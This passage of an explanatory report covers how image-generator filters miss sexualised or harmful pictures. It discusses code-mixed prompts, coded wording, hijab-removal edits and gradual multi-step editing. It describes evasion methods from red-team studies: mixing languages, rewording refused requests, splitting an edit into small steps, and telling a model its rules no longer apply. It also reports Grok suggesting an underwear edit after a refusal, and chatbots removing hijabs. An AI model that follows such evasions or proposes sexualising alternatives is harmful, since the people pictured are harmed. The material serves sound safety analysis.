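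These figures depend on how realistic the dialect was. A language model wrote the dialect versions, and people who speak these dialects may not write prompts that way. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate these versions back into standard English and found that the meaning had barely changed, but that check can't show that the wording was natural.

Slang is harder to check by translating requests into English before filtering them, because translation can remove the slang meaning. For example, the German word "Armleuchter" means a branched candlestick, but it is also a mild insult for a fool. If the translation says "candlestick", an English filter meant to block insults will miss it.

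Whether this causes a miss depends on which text the generator receives. If it receives the translation, it draws a candlestick, so the insult is missing from both the text and the picture. If it receives the original and processes the slang correctly, it can draw what the user meant even though the filter checked only the translation. Translation is safest when the filter and the generator use the same translated text, although the user may then get the wrong picture.

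Pladet suspected that DALL·E 3 lost part of the Dutch prompts' meaning in translation, because pictures made from Dutch prompts matched those prompts less well than pictures made from English prompts matched theirs. For sexual prompts, the median score was 0.188 in Dutch and 0.236 in English. But Pladet again used CLIP to compare the pictures with the original Dutch text, so the lower score may reflect how poorly CLIP's encoder handles Dutch. A fairer test would have compared each picture with the English prompt from which Pladet made the Dutch one.

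### Mixed languages in everyday prompts

Mixing languages in a request, known as code-mixing, gives a filter less evidence in each language. A classifier may have learned from many English requests and a fair number in Hindi but very few that combine the two. If an operator uses a different filter for each language, it's unclear which one should check a mixed sentence. People also write some languages in the Latin alphabet without a standard spelling, so even familiar words may appear in unfamiliar forms.

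Most research on mixed-language requests and safety is about chatbots. *Code Mixologist* (2026), a survey of language models for mixed-language text, reports that chatbots often comply with harmful mixed-language requests that they would refuse in English. It attributes this to "lexical dilution", meaning that fewer of the words match a keyword filter's list. A chatbot's answer shows whether it has complied, but an image generator can accept a request and still not produce the prohibited picture.

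Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) studied this question in image generators in *Going PLACES*. The team, led from Google DeepMind, worked with universities in Ghana, Nigeria and the Indian states of Karnataka and Punjab. It chose cities outside the capitals and largest urban centres because testers there are under-represented in safety research. The team presented the results that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

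Each university could recruit up to 200 students and up to 15 staff to supervise them. Over 12 weeks, each group aimed to write 5,000 prompts that made image models fail. The students first attended workshops on AI safety, where the organisers encouraged them to write text that looked harmless and to draw on local knowledge and the languages they normally used. Payment averaged $120 to $150 per person. The work could be upsetting, and about 39% of the students in Punjab used a counsellor the project provided.

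A student typed a prompt and saw 12 pictures, at most two from any one model, without the models' names. If a picture seemed harmful, the student submitted it with an explanation of the harm, the method used, any group it targeted and a new prompt describing what the picture showed. Supervisors checked the submissions. The resulting dataset, PLACES, contains 26,139 prompt-picture pairs from about 20,500 different prompts. Many of the harms reflect local norms that standard safety categories leave out.

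About 20% of the prompts mixed languages within a sentence. One was a request for a group of "dabbobi", the Hausa word for animals, on a ranch in Nigeria's Kano state. Nobody is trying to hide anything there. A filter that treated mixed language as suspicious in itself would penalise an ordinary way of writing.

The students also found that image generators took some current English slang literally, such as a verb for eating used to compliment an outfit. But the generators did pick up on some local references whose associations are familiar mainly to people from India, and students in Punjab used these to obtain sexual pictures.

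### What the code-mixing test found

Rastogi and colleagues tested whether mixing languages gets prompts past text filters. They ran the mixed-language prompts from PLACES through ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, and Perspective API. They then translated the non-English parts into English with Google Translate and ran the prompts through both classifiers again.

| Result for each prompt | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
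|---|---|---|
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |
| Flagged only in English | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Flagged only in the mixed original | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged in neither version | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| **All prompts flagged in English** | **5.46%** | **20.93%** |
| **All prompts flagged in the mixed original** | **4.90%** | **20.63%** |

Rastogi and colleagues focus on the prompts that each classifier flagged in English but passed in mixed-language form. ShieldGemma flagged 5.46% of all prompts in English, but passed 39% of those (2.13% of all prompts) in mixed form. Perspective API flagged 20.93% in English and passed 25% of those (5.27% of all prompts) in mixed form. The researchers conclude that mixed-language prompts can get around filters that would catch the same prompts in English.

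The opposite change was almost as common. ShieldGemma passed the English versions of 32% of the prompts it flagged in mixed form (1.57 out of 4.90), and Perspective API passed 24% (4.97 out of 20.63). Someone could therefore also get around Perspective API by translating a mixed-language prompt into English, and this would work about as often as the reverse.

The totals therefore changed by much less than 39% and 25%. Perspective API flagged almost the same share of the prompts in English (20.93%) as in mixed form (20.63%). ShieldGemma's total fell by about a tenth, from 5.46% to 4.90%.

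Even that drop may be due to chance. Rastogi and colleagues don't report how many prompts they tested or whether the differences are statistically significant. If they tested a full fifth of the dataset, about 4,100 prompts, ShieldGemma flagged about 88 prompts only in their English version and 65 only in their mixed-language version. If mixing languages had no effect on average, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time. For Perspective API, the numbers would be about 217 and 204, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time.

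### Evasion, noise and machine translation

Any rewording would change some verdicts. Both classifiers flagged a prompt when its score passed 0.5, so a prompt that scored 0.51 in one version and 0.49 in the other counts as a change even though the two scores are almost the same. Counting only the prompts flagged in English makes the effect seem larger, because many of those barely passed the threshold. A small change in wording will push some of them below it, while prompts that start below it in English and rise above it are left out.

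PLACES doesn't compare each prompt with an English paraphrase, which would show how many changes come from rewording alone. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison for dialect. They added random typing errors to standard English until the encoder placed the text as far from the original as the dialect version. Filters' reactions to the dialect and to the typing errors differed by as much as 28 percentage points. Non-standard language can therefore affect a filter differently from random errors that shift the text equally far, so some of the changes in PLACES are probably more than noise.

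Machine translation adds another uncertainty. If Google Translate chose a harsher or milder word than the writer meant, the change in meaning could change the verdict. The software that identified the languages also made mistakes. It detected languages such as Greek and Russian, which Rastogi and colleagues excluded from one of their analyses because people in the four regions were unlikely to speak them. Some prompts it labelled as mixed may have been English sentences with an unfamiliar name.

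Translating a single word can change a classifier's verdict. In one published example, a classifier flagged a request for a man holding a rope when the word for rope was in Hausa, but passed it in English. In another, translating a single noun led to a flag. These changes are not necessarily errors, because the researchers compared the classifier's two verdicts with each other, not with a separate judgement of whether the text broke a rule.

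Code-mixing can still do harm even though the totals are nearly equal, because someone trying to get past a filter can write a request several ways and keep the version that works. Every prompt that passes only in mixed form is useful to that person. If the filter flags a prompt only in mixed form, they can try another version. Those refusals matter more to people who mix languages out of habit, who may not know why the filter refused them or that an English version would pass. The 39% and 25% are therefore most relevant to deliberate evasion, while the totals are most relevant to everyday use.

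Language was also only a small part of why the text classifiers missed harmful prompts in PLACES. Even in English, ShieldGemma passed more than 94% of the prompts, although a student had judged an image made from each one harmful. Many of those harms were stereotypes or cultural errors, which such a classifier is not built to detect, and the organisers had asked for prompts that looked harmless. Better coverage of Hausa or Punjabi would not have changed the result for most of them.

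The test provides limited evidence about sexualised pictures. Sexual content is a small part of PLACES, and the code-mixing results concern only the text. Rastogi and colleagues ran an image classifier on the submitted pictures but did not separate its results by language. Since students submitted only prompts that had worked, the dataset can't show how often mixed-language prompts fail. The pictures also came from older models, including Imagen 2 and several early versions of Stable Diffusion.

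The newer experiments leave part of this gap open. Leng and colleagues tested more recent generators in Chinese with the external filters off, and Kim and colleagues tested filters on dialects with an old version of Stable Diffusion. Neither team sent mixed-language requests to a current commercial generator with all its filters running. That test would need English paraphrases for comparison. It would also need a count of the prohibited pictures that reached the user, because Pladet's results show how much that count can differ from the number of requests a filter lets through.

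## Who decides what counts as a sexualised picture?

The companies that run image generators mostly decide. Their staff write the rules, and their filters apply some version of those rules to each request and picture. No one can count a filter's misses without first deciding which pictures it should have stopped. That is fairly simple for nudity but much harder when the person is clothed, because whether a picture sexualises someone depends on pose, clothing, setting, local custom and the person's consent.

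### Why skin is easier to measure

A rule against nudity can list the body parts that a picture must not show. Meta's *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity* policy for Facebook and Instagram contains such a list and covers AI-generated pictures, whether or not they look like photographs. Meta still makes exceptions for real-world art and some medical and educational material.

Nobody has an equivalent list for sexualisation. Suppose a woman posts a photograph of herself in a bikini at the beach, and a colleague uses an image generator to put the same bikini on her in a photograph from the office. Both pictures show the same amount of skin, but most people would say only the second sexualises her. An image classifier might detect the office setting, but it can't detect that she never agreed, because nothing in the picture shows that.

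Researchers who need a number sometimes measure skin instead. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) uses this ratio, in which each term is an area of the picture:

skin exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

The top line of the ratio leaves out the face, because otherwise every portrait would score high. It also leaves out hair, and the ratio takes no account of what the person pictured considers undressed. In an invented example, a woman in a hijab and a long dress fills 100 units of a picture: 5 of body skin (her hands), 10 of face and 85 of clothes. Her score is 0.05. An edit that replaces the hijab with 12 units of hair and 3 of bare neck raises it to 0.08. A different edit to the original picture, which replaces the dress with a swimsuit and exposes 55 more units of skin, raises it to 0.60. A filter with a threshold of 0.30 would block the swimsuit and allow the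 bare head, even if the woman felt that both edits had undressed her.

Trained classifiers can respond to more than skin, but they learn what counts as sexual from labelled examples. The same paper also uses a classifier from the company Freepik that sorts pictures into four levels, from neutral to high. Its 100,000 training pictures had synthetic labels, meaning that software assigned them, so another program rather than a person made some of the decisions about what counts as sexual.

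### What the companies' rules cover

OpenAI's current rules are in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. Google has one document for its chatbot, *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, and another for users, *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, the company behind Grok, sets out its rules in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026). Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* apply even to pictures users make in private.

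| Company | Sexual pictures of invented adults | Sexual pictures of real adults |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans sexual violence; no general rule on other sexual content | Bans "non-consensual intimate content" |
| Google | Bans pornography and explicit sexual acts | Bans non-consensual intimate imagery |
| SpaceXSI | No general ban | Bans "undressing or nudifying" and edits that place someone in "an intimate or sexual context" |
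| Midjourney | Bans nudity and "sexualized imagery" | Same ban, with "especially strict action" against offenders |

All four companies also ban sexualised pictures of children. They differ most over invented adults. Elon Musk has said that Grok should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in R-rated films, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. Midjourney tells users to avoid pictures of people in showers or on toilets, even if the pictures aren't sexual.

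Google's two documents use different tests. The Gemini guidelines concern what a picture shows, such as "sexual body parts in an explicit manner", while the policy for users forbids making one for purposes such as "pornography or sexual gratification". A filter can check what a picture shows far more easily than why someone wants it, because the same nude study could be for a life-drawing class or for gratification.

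None of the four companies defines "intimate" or "sexualised" in these documents, so whoever builds the filter has to decide what the words mean. At OpenAI, models make part of that decision. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 describes a safety model trained to reason about the company's content policies, but does not print the policies. In the test described earlier, another model graded which pictures broke the rules. If both models applied "intimate" only to nudity, a picture of a woman stripped of her hijab would count as safe, and the published miss rate would not include it.

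Users can't work out the rules from the filter either. Midjourney warns that a request may break the rules even if the filter lets it through. It also reserves the right to act against users who violate the "spirit" of the guidelines, and tells users that its decision-making is "not a democracy".

### The hijab and the dress

On 1 October, Young (2026) reported in *ChatGPT and Grok remove hijabs from images in Guardian chatbot tests* that the Guardian had asked chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. ChatGPT and Grok did so, but both refused to remove a dress from an AI-generated woman. Anthropic's Claude, which has no image-editing feature, replied that it would not remove someone's hijab even if it could.

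According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026), Gemini at first refused the Guardian's request to show a woman without her hijab. Its stated reason was that it could not alter real people's appearance without their permission. When the Guardian reworded the request, Gemini produced the image. The woman did not exist, so consent can't explain why the two requests had different results. The refusal more likely depended on how the first request was phrased, which is the weakness that coded wording exploits. Gemini also refused to remove a Sikh man's turban until the Guardian reworded that request. It removed a Catholic nun's habit, and ChatGPT removed both the turban and the habit.

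Grok's explanation was that removing a hijab is a "relatively straightforward clothing/hair change", while ChatGPT's was that removing a dress "would expose the person's body". Both answers set the limit at a bare body, so a head covering counts as an accessory. Grok also offered a milder edit of the dress picture that would have left the woman in underwear. This would have avoided nudity but still sexualised her, although SpaceXSI bans such edits only for real people.

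A chatbot's account of its refusal is weak evidence of what the filter did, because the language model generates a plausible explanation and may have no record of the filter's decision. ChatGPT later accepted that uncovering a woman's hair "can be a meaningful violation of privacy or religious practice". The model could evidently produce that argument, but the edit had still gone through.

The test also used only invented people, so it does not show that ChatGPT would remove a hijab from a photograph of a real woman. When Reuters asked ChatGPT to edit pictures of real people, it refused on the grounds that changing someone's clothing without their consent was wrong. If applied consistently, that reasoning would also rule out removing a woman's hijab without her consent.

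Real women have been the targets of such edits. The Guardian ran its test after Julien Odoul, a far-right member of the French parliament, posted an altered picture of a Muslim woman with her hijab and long-sleeved dress removed. The newspaper could not establish who altered the picture or with what software. In January 2026 WIRED reviewed 500 Grok images and found that about 5% showed women with religious or cultural clothing either removed or added. A filter that measures skin is especially unsuited to catching edits that add clothing, since they can lower the score.

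In November Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com, sued xAI and X over pictures that Grok had allegedly posted under a photograph of her. Grok allegedly showed her in lingerie in some and removed her hijab and outfit in another. The allegations are unproven. The complaint argues that removing the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization", according to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). If the court accepts that argument, it will adopt a broader idea of sexualisation than the one in Grok's answer to the Guardian.

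Eviane Leidig of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American think tank, told the Guardian that de-veiling "may not be distinctly violative" of platform rules "but it's still harmful". The centre had earlier studied 1,326 posts of AI-generated images in India and found that sexualised pictures of Muslim women drew the most engagement, with 6.7 million interactions.

Some tools remove hijabs from photographs, apparently without being asked. In a letter in Dawn, *AI algorithms have anti-Muslim biases* (2026), a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes uploading photographs of women in hijabs to 25 paid services that make portraits and other pictures. Twenty-two replaced the hijab with invented hair. The letter describes the experiment only briefly, but if it is accurate, better prompt filters would not prevent such edits.

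### Harms that were not on the form

Rastogi and colleagues found a broader mismatch of this kind in PLACES, the collection of harmful pictures that students in Ghana, Nigeria and India submitted. The submission form listed standard types of harm and had an "Other" option with space for a comment, which about 15% of submissions included. A language model grouped the comments from Ghana, Karnataka and Punjab, and two researchers then went through the groups by hand. Nigeria had too few comments to include.

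Many comments described a mismatch between the harms that safety guidelines list and a particular community's moral limits, which the team calls "normative dissonance". In Ghana, one picture was objectionable because it showed a man waving with his left hand. In Karnataka, a student expected Indian children to greet an elder by touching the elder's feet, but the generator drew a handshake. Others objected to pictures of people wearing sandals inside a temple.

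Few of the submissions were sexual, so PLACES can't show how ideas of sexualisation differ between the four regions. It does show that people given a standard list of harms will report harms that aren't on it. The hijab edits fit that pattern, because the harm depends on what the garment means to the person wearing it. The participants were all university students, who Rastogi and colleagues think had probably seen more Western media than most people around them, so the gap between the standard list and what people consider harmful could be larger among their neighbours.

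Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a generator should do about such cases. Refusing to draw a left-handed wave would make little sense for most users, and changing the hand without telling them would be wrong for some.

### Do classifiers treat women's pictures as more sexual?

Even when everyone accepts a rule, an image classifier may apply it more strictly to pictures of women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) cites a 2023 warning by Mauro and Schellmann that classifiers tend to flag more pictures of women than of men as sexually suggestive. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on art, and two wrongly flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men.

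*Large image datasets* (2020) found a related pattern in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The study added up a classifier's scores for three of its five categories: "hentai" (sexual cartoons), "porn" and "sexy". The classes with the highest average scores mostly showed young women, and the bikini class averaged 0.859. This is weaker evidence of bias than the art study's, because photographs of bikinis do show more skin than most.

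People do not always share the classifiers' tendency. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated AI-generated pictures of women from neutral prompts as less sexual or otherwise unsuitable than pictures of men from either flattering or unflattering prompts. But those prompts differed in more than gender, as did the artworks and the ImageNet photographs. A clean test would use pairs of pictures that differed only in the person's gender, with the same pose, clothing and setting.

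Some classifiers probably do score pictures of women higher than similar pictures of men, but these studies don't show by how much. Suppose matching swimwear advertisements score 0.30 with a man and 0.45 with a woman. An operator who lowered the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40, hoping to protect women by catching more sexualised pictures, would block only the woman's advertisement.

### One global rule or several local ones

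A single rule for every country lets developers test one standard thoroughly and prevents users from getting around it by pretending to be somewhere else. Pictures also cross borders, so a woman in Jakarta gains little from a strict Indonesian rule if someone in Texas can edit her photograph.

People also disagree about the norms of their own communities. One picture that students submitted to PLACES as harmful showed a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. A filter that followed that objection would block an ordinary picture of a religious minority. A filter built to enforce local standards of modesty could likewise refuse a woman's picture of herself because her neighbours disapprove of her clothes.

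Supporters of local rules can reply that a global rule has local origins too. Rastogi and colleagues argue that existing safety frameworks follow a Western default, and the Guardian test is consistent with that because the systems protected the parts of the body that Western custom covers. A system can, at least technically, take account of other customs. In the test by Jang and colleagues, a language model gave regionally offensive prompts higher harm scores when told to judge them as an expert on the region.

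In January 2026 X, the social network that hosts Grok, barred Grok's account there from editing real people into revealing clothing anywhere in the world, but barred generating such pictures only where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. A woman's protection could therefore depend on where the user was. xAI explained the worldwide ban with the phrase "revealing clothing such as bikinis", in a post quoted in Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). That wording does not obviously cover edits involving a hijab, and local law may not cover them either. Reuters describes the American Take It Down law as one that could apply to full nudity and explicit sex acts.

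A global rule based on consent would avoid much of this dispute for pictures of real people. The company would have to decide only whether the person had agreed to the change, not whether hair is intimate in a given country. Google's help page on its policy already lists using someone's image without consent as a violation of privacy. OpenAI has tried a narrower rule for public figures, which its then head of model behaviour explained in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. Public figures can put themselves on an opt-out list, though this helps only those who know the list exists.

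A consent rule would still block some legitimate edits, because many people edit pictures of themselves and a filter can't verify who is in a photograph or what they agreed to. The rule wouldn't help with pictures of invented people, which would still require a choice between global and local standards. To enforce it, a filter would have to compare the finished picture with the uploaded original, since a portrait of a bareheaded woman doesn't show that she was wearing a hijab before the edit.

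## Why can a series of small edits pass when one request would not?

A series of small edits can pass because many filters check each request, or each picture, separately. A single request for a sexualised version of a photograph reveals the whole aim to the prompt filter. If the user splits the same change into five requests, the filter checks each one alone, and another user might send any of them for an ordinary reason. Coded wording and unfamiliar languages get through because the filter misclassifies the words, but in step-by-step editing it can classify every instruction correctly and still let the prohibited result through.

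*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a paper about text chatbots, calls the general problem "Conversational Risk Accumulation". Several turns together make a conversation unsafe, although no single turn clearly breaks a rule. Unlike text chat, image editing produces a picture at every turn, which a filter can check along with the request.

### What a check on one instruction leaves out

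An editing instruction often means little without the picture it applies to. The operator in the earlier example wants to keep candles out of its pictures. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a birthday cake with a row of empty candle holders and asks the generator to fill them. Neither the request nor the photograph includes candles, so a filter has to consider them together to predict the result.

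Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, measured how much the uploaded picture affects what commercial image editors refuse. They took 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, from 11 categories of risk, and sent each one with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the editor to blur or tone down sensitive content, and three asked for something harmful. Because the wording never changed, any difference in refusals between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures themselves.

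| Share of requests refused | Google's Nano Banana | OpenAI's GPT Image 1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instruction, safe picture | 86.9% | 81.5% |
| Harmful instruction, unsafe picture | 87.3% | 81.7% |
| Neutral instruction, safe picture | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Neutral instruction, unsafe picture | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| Instruction to blur or tone down, unsafe picture | 20.2% | 20.5% |

When the instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. When the instruction was neutral, both systems accepted more than three quarters of the requests to edit an unsafe picture. They also refused about a fifth of the requests to make an unsafe picture safer, so they didn't reliably distinguish edits that reduce harm from edits that leave it in place.

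Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether a neutral edit of an unsafe picture should be refused. Brightening a violent photograph, for example, adds no violence to it. The result matters for step-by-step editing mainly because it shows how much the decision to refuse depends on the wording of the request.

The wording of an instruction can be poor evidence that it is harmful. OpenAI's free moderation classifier gave two of the three harmful instructions a score of only 0.063 when it received the text alone, so a filter that blocked requests above 0.50 would have passed both. GPT Image refused one of the two every time and accepted the other in a third of cases, which led Yang and colleagues to suspect that it was reacting to particular words.

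Scoring the picture and the request together doesn't automatically fix this. The unsafe pictures averaged 0.326 on OpenAI's classifier by themselves, but the same pictures averaged 0.195 with a neutral instruction, evidently because the harmless words diluted the score. A filter with a threshold of 0.25 would block a picture with these average scores if it were submitted alone, but pass it with a request to improve its quality.

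Sexual content was the main exception to the pattern. Across all nine instructions, GPT Image accepted 60.4% of requests involving the safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of those involving the unsafe ones. Nano Banana accepted 65.2% and 24.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the long development of nudity classifiers. They chose the unsafe pictures with the highest scores in each category, but the pictures in the middle of a gradual series are milder and give a classifier less to detect.

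### An invented example of drift

A series of small edits can change a picture substantially without failing any check. In a hypothetical example, an image classifier blocks any image that scores above 0.70 for sexual content, and a prompt filter blocks any instruction that scores above 0.50. A user starts with a photograph that scores 0.05 and requests five edits. Each instruction scores 0.10, and each edit raises the image's score by 0.12. The final image scores 0.65, so neither filter blocks any of the steps.

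| Invented example | Instruction score | Picture score | Rise since previous picture | Rise since original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | – | 0.05 | – | – |
| Edit 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Edit 2 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Edit 3 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Edit 4 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Edit 5 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

The user passes all ten of the filters' checks. The final picture scores 0.65, just under the threshold but 0.60 higher than the original photograph. If the photograph shows a real woman, that rise is a better measure of what the user did to her than the final score. The classifier could give the same score to an unedited picture, such as a swimwear advertisement she had posed for.

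To detect the drift, a filter has to compare the result with the original photograph. Comparing each picture with the one before it wouldn't help, because the difference is always 0.12. Adding up the instruction scores wouldn't help much either, because five harmless requests rated 0.10 each would also total 0.50.

A classifier that receives only the picture gives it the same score however many requests the user made to produce it. In the example, a sixth edit of the same size would bring the score to 0.77, and the classifier would block the image. The example therefore does not show that small edits defeat an image classifier.

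Splitting the request therefore helps mainly against the prompt filter. Suppose one sentence asking for the whole change would score 0.80. The prompt filter would refuse it before the generator drew anything, even though the picture would have scored 0.65 and passed the image check.

### When the weakness is real

If the prompt filter stops working, the number of violations an operator misses depends on how good its image classifier is. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, described earlier, allows a rough estimate. If splitting the requests had got all of them past the prompt layer and changed nothing else, the combined miss rate would have risen to that of the image layer alone, from 3.9% to 12.7% in standard mode and from 12.5% to 23.1% in thinking mode. OpenAI did not test split requests, so these are worst cases for the loss of one layer, but they show that a prompt filter can catch a substantial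 share of what even a fairly good image classifier misses.

The online version of Alibaba's image editor Qwen seems to block requests based almost entirely on the picture, although Yang and colleagues describe its filter as basic text filtering. When they ran the model on their own computers, it carried out every edit, while the online version blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual pictures. Across all categories, the online version blocked 12.0% of neutral instructions and 12.3% of harmful ones when the picture was unsafe, and about 2% or fewer of either when the picture was safe. A filter of this type would treat the last picture in a gradual series much like any other upload.

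A better classifier doesn't help if the rule forbids more than the classifier measures. If an operator bans edits that sexualise real people but sets its threshold to catch nudity, a picture could break the rule and still score below the threshold. Gradual editing makes this more likely because it tends to produce pictures close to the threshold, where a small scoring error can also change the result.

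The harm can also lie entirely in the difference between the original picture and the edited one, as when someone removes a woman's hijab from her photograph without her consent. No check on either picture alone will detect this harm, however accurate the check is.

In other cases small edits gain the user nothing. If the final picture is plainly explicit, an accurate classifier will block it. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) offers modest evidence that such checks can work. Its researchers wanted to use Nano Banana to turn safe pictures into harmful ones for a dataset, but the tool would not produce explicit harmful content, so they had to concentrate on changes of context and borderline adjustments. If the operator's rules allow the final picture, the filter has not failed by letting it through.

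### What conversation memory adds

Early image generators treated every request as new. A user who changed one word got a different picture, usually with a different face, so it was hard to edit a picture in steps. Newer systems keep the earlier instructions and pictures in the conversation, so the person, pose and room carry over from one picture to the next and small changes accumulate.

Memory also makes instructions shorter and less informative. Someone who has already described a scene doesn't need to describe it again, so the latest message may name only the thing to change. With uploads, a user can start from a photograph of a real person without writing anything about them. In both cases, the text contains less information for a prompt filter to check.

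In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme version of this problem, in which every picture is acceptable and only the sequence is harmful. They illustrate it with two pages from a Nazi children's book of 1936. On the first, a prosperous couple consults a thin Jewish lawyer. On the second, the couple is poor and the lawyer is fat and rich. Neither drawing is hateful by itself, but together they imply that the lawyer robbed his clients.

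The researchers split 55 hateful stories into two to five ordinary-looking scenes each. They wrote the requests in English and Chinese, asked for three visual styles, and ran every version three times on five models from Google and OpenAI, for a total of 4,950 sessions. If a model refused a scene, they sent the same request once more. Depending on the model, 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions ended without a complete story. Human annotators judged 80.4% to 99.0% of the finished stories hateful. The two lowest rates reflect weaker image generation rather than better filtering, because they came from older models that garbled Chinese lettering and so lost the point of the story.

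Classifiers missed many hateful stories even when they received all the pictures at once. The best general-purpose model that Leng and colleagues tried recognised 67.5% of the stories, and Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety checks, recognised 1.4%. A monitor designed to use the user's accumulated requests did much better, so the conversation contained usable evidence of the hateful content.

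These rates don't apply to sexualised pictures, because a series of edits that ends in nudity produces a picture that breaks a rule, whereas a hateful story can be told without one. Hateful stories are more like unwanted edits of a real person's photograph, where the original and the result may both look acceptable.

Research on chatbots that discuss pictures suggests the same. *SafeMT* (2025) tested 17 such models and found that harmful dialogues succeeded more often as they got longer. Some of that rise may occur simply because a longer dialogue gives a model more chances to fail. If the risk of failure were a constant 5% per turn, 23% of five-turn dialogues would contain at least one failure. *LLaVAShield* (2025) argues that checking one turn, or only the text or only the pictures, is poorly suited to dialogues whose risk is spread across turns, text and pictures.

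A filter with access to the history still has to interpret it. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) tests this with pairs of dialogues about the same picture, one with a harmful ending and one with a protective ending. In its example, both dialogues begin with the same questions about people near a cliff edge. The user then asks about safety equipment in one and moves towards causing a fall in the other. A filter that stopped the conversation before the last question would also stop the user who wanted safety advice. Similarly, in image editing, a designer trying out costumes for a swimming scene may send the same first few instructions as someone trying to undress a colleague.

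### Assistants that refuse and then offer less

A conversational assistant can also suggest the next step itself. Grok did this in the Guardian's test after refusing to remove the dress: it said that it would consider a "less explicit version", such as underwear or a "partial reveal", Tech Times UK reported. (Gemini's change of answer in the same test was a different weakness, because it followed a rewording of the request and not a build-up of edits.)

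Offering an alternative to a refused edit is often sensible, because a user whose request was innocent still gets something useful. But an alternative that is milder than the request can still be a large change from the original photograph. Suppose the refused edit would have scored 0.90 on the invented scale used above, and the alternative scores 0.60. The alternative is 0.30 below the request but 0.55 above the original photograph. By accepting it, the user would cover almost the whole distance of the five-edit series in one step, at the assistant's suggestion.

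The Guardian's test doesn't show that Grok would have produced the milder picture, or that its filters would have allowed it. But the user can learn from the offer alone which edit the assistant treats as acceptable. Grok could avoid this by offering an alternative that left the woman no more exposed than in the original.

### One small test of Nano Banana

Kulkarni and Tawade (2025), in *Safety Evaluation of Google’s Gemini Nano Banana Image Model*, tried gradual editing on a commercial generator with its filters running, using Gemini's public website as an ordinary user would. They made 24 attempts across eight cases and report that these produced 21 pictures. Two reviewers labelled each picture safe, suggestive (revealing clothing or sexual undertones) or explicit (nudity or sexual acts).

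The paper reports that 19 of the 21 pictures were unsafe, but that figure includes the 12 suggestive ones, a group the paper describes as not explicitly banned. The totals also don't match the pictures listed case by case.

| Label | Reported total | Pictures listed in the eight cases |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2 | 3 |
| Suggestive | 12 | 10 |
| Explicit | 7 | 6 |
| All pictures | 21 | 19 |

Only one of the eight cases used gradual edits alone. It began with a fully clothed, invented woman and moved towards more revealing clothes over eight requests. Gemini never refused or gave a warning, and the pictures went from safe to suggestive. When the last request was for nudity, Gemini kept her covered. All six explicit pictures listed case by case came from sessions that used an ambiguous request or told the model that its rules no longer applied. One of those sessions also included gradual additions,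 but its first picture was already explicit.

Kulkarni and Tawade conclude that Gemini evaluated each turn separately and failed to track where the conversation was heading. A simpler explanation fits the gradual case equally well. If Google's rules allowed every picture up to the last, a filter that checked only finished pictures would have behaved the same way while applying those rules correctly.

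An accidental comparison in the study also weakens the case that gradual editing helps get past the filter. In a separate chat, the researchers entered a description of the last picture in the series as a single request, and Gemini drew a matching picture without objecting, so the small steps had not been needed. A direct request for pornography failed, but the attempt to reach nudity through gradual edits failed too.

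The study included only one gradual series, which is too few to estimate how often such a series succeeds. Even if nine in ten ended in nudity, a single trial would be blocked one time in ten. The labels are also uncertain, because the reviewers called one picture in the series suggestive and the next one safe, although the edit between them had barely changed the outfit. The woman was invented in every case, so the study doesn't test what Gemini would do with a photograph of a real person.

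### How much does splitting a request add?

To measure the effect of the steps, a test has to aim for the same result with and without them. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) did this by turning each of 781 descriptions of unsafe pictures into a single text request, a single edit of an uploaded picture, and a series of four turns that created a picture and then edited it three times. Three AI models judged whether each result was unsafe. On a sample that people also rated, the models' average severity scores correlated closely with the human ones (0.962).

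| Attempts that produced an unsafe picture | One text request | One edit | Four-turn series |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 (Nano Banana) | 44.0% | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 73.1% | 57.4% | 53.9% |
| BAGEL | 66.8% | 55.0% | 60.2% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

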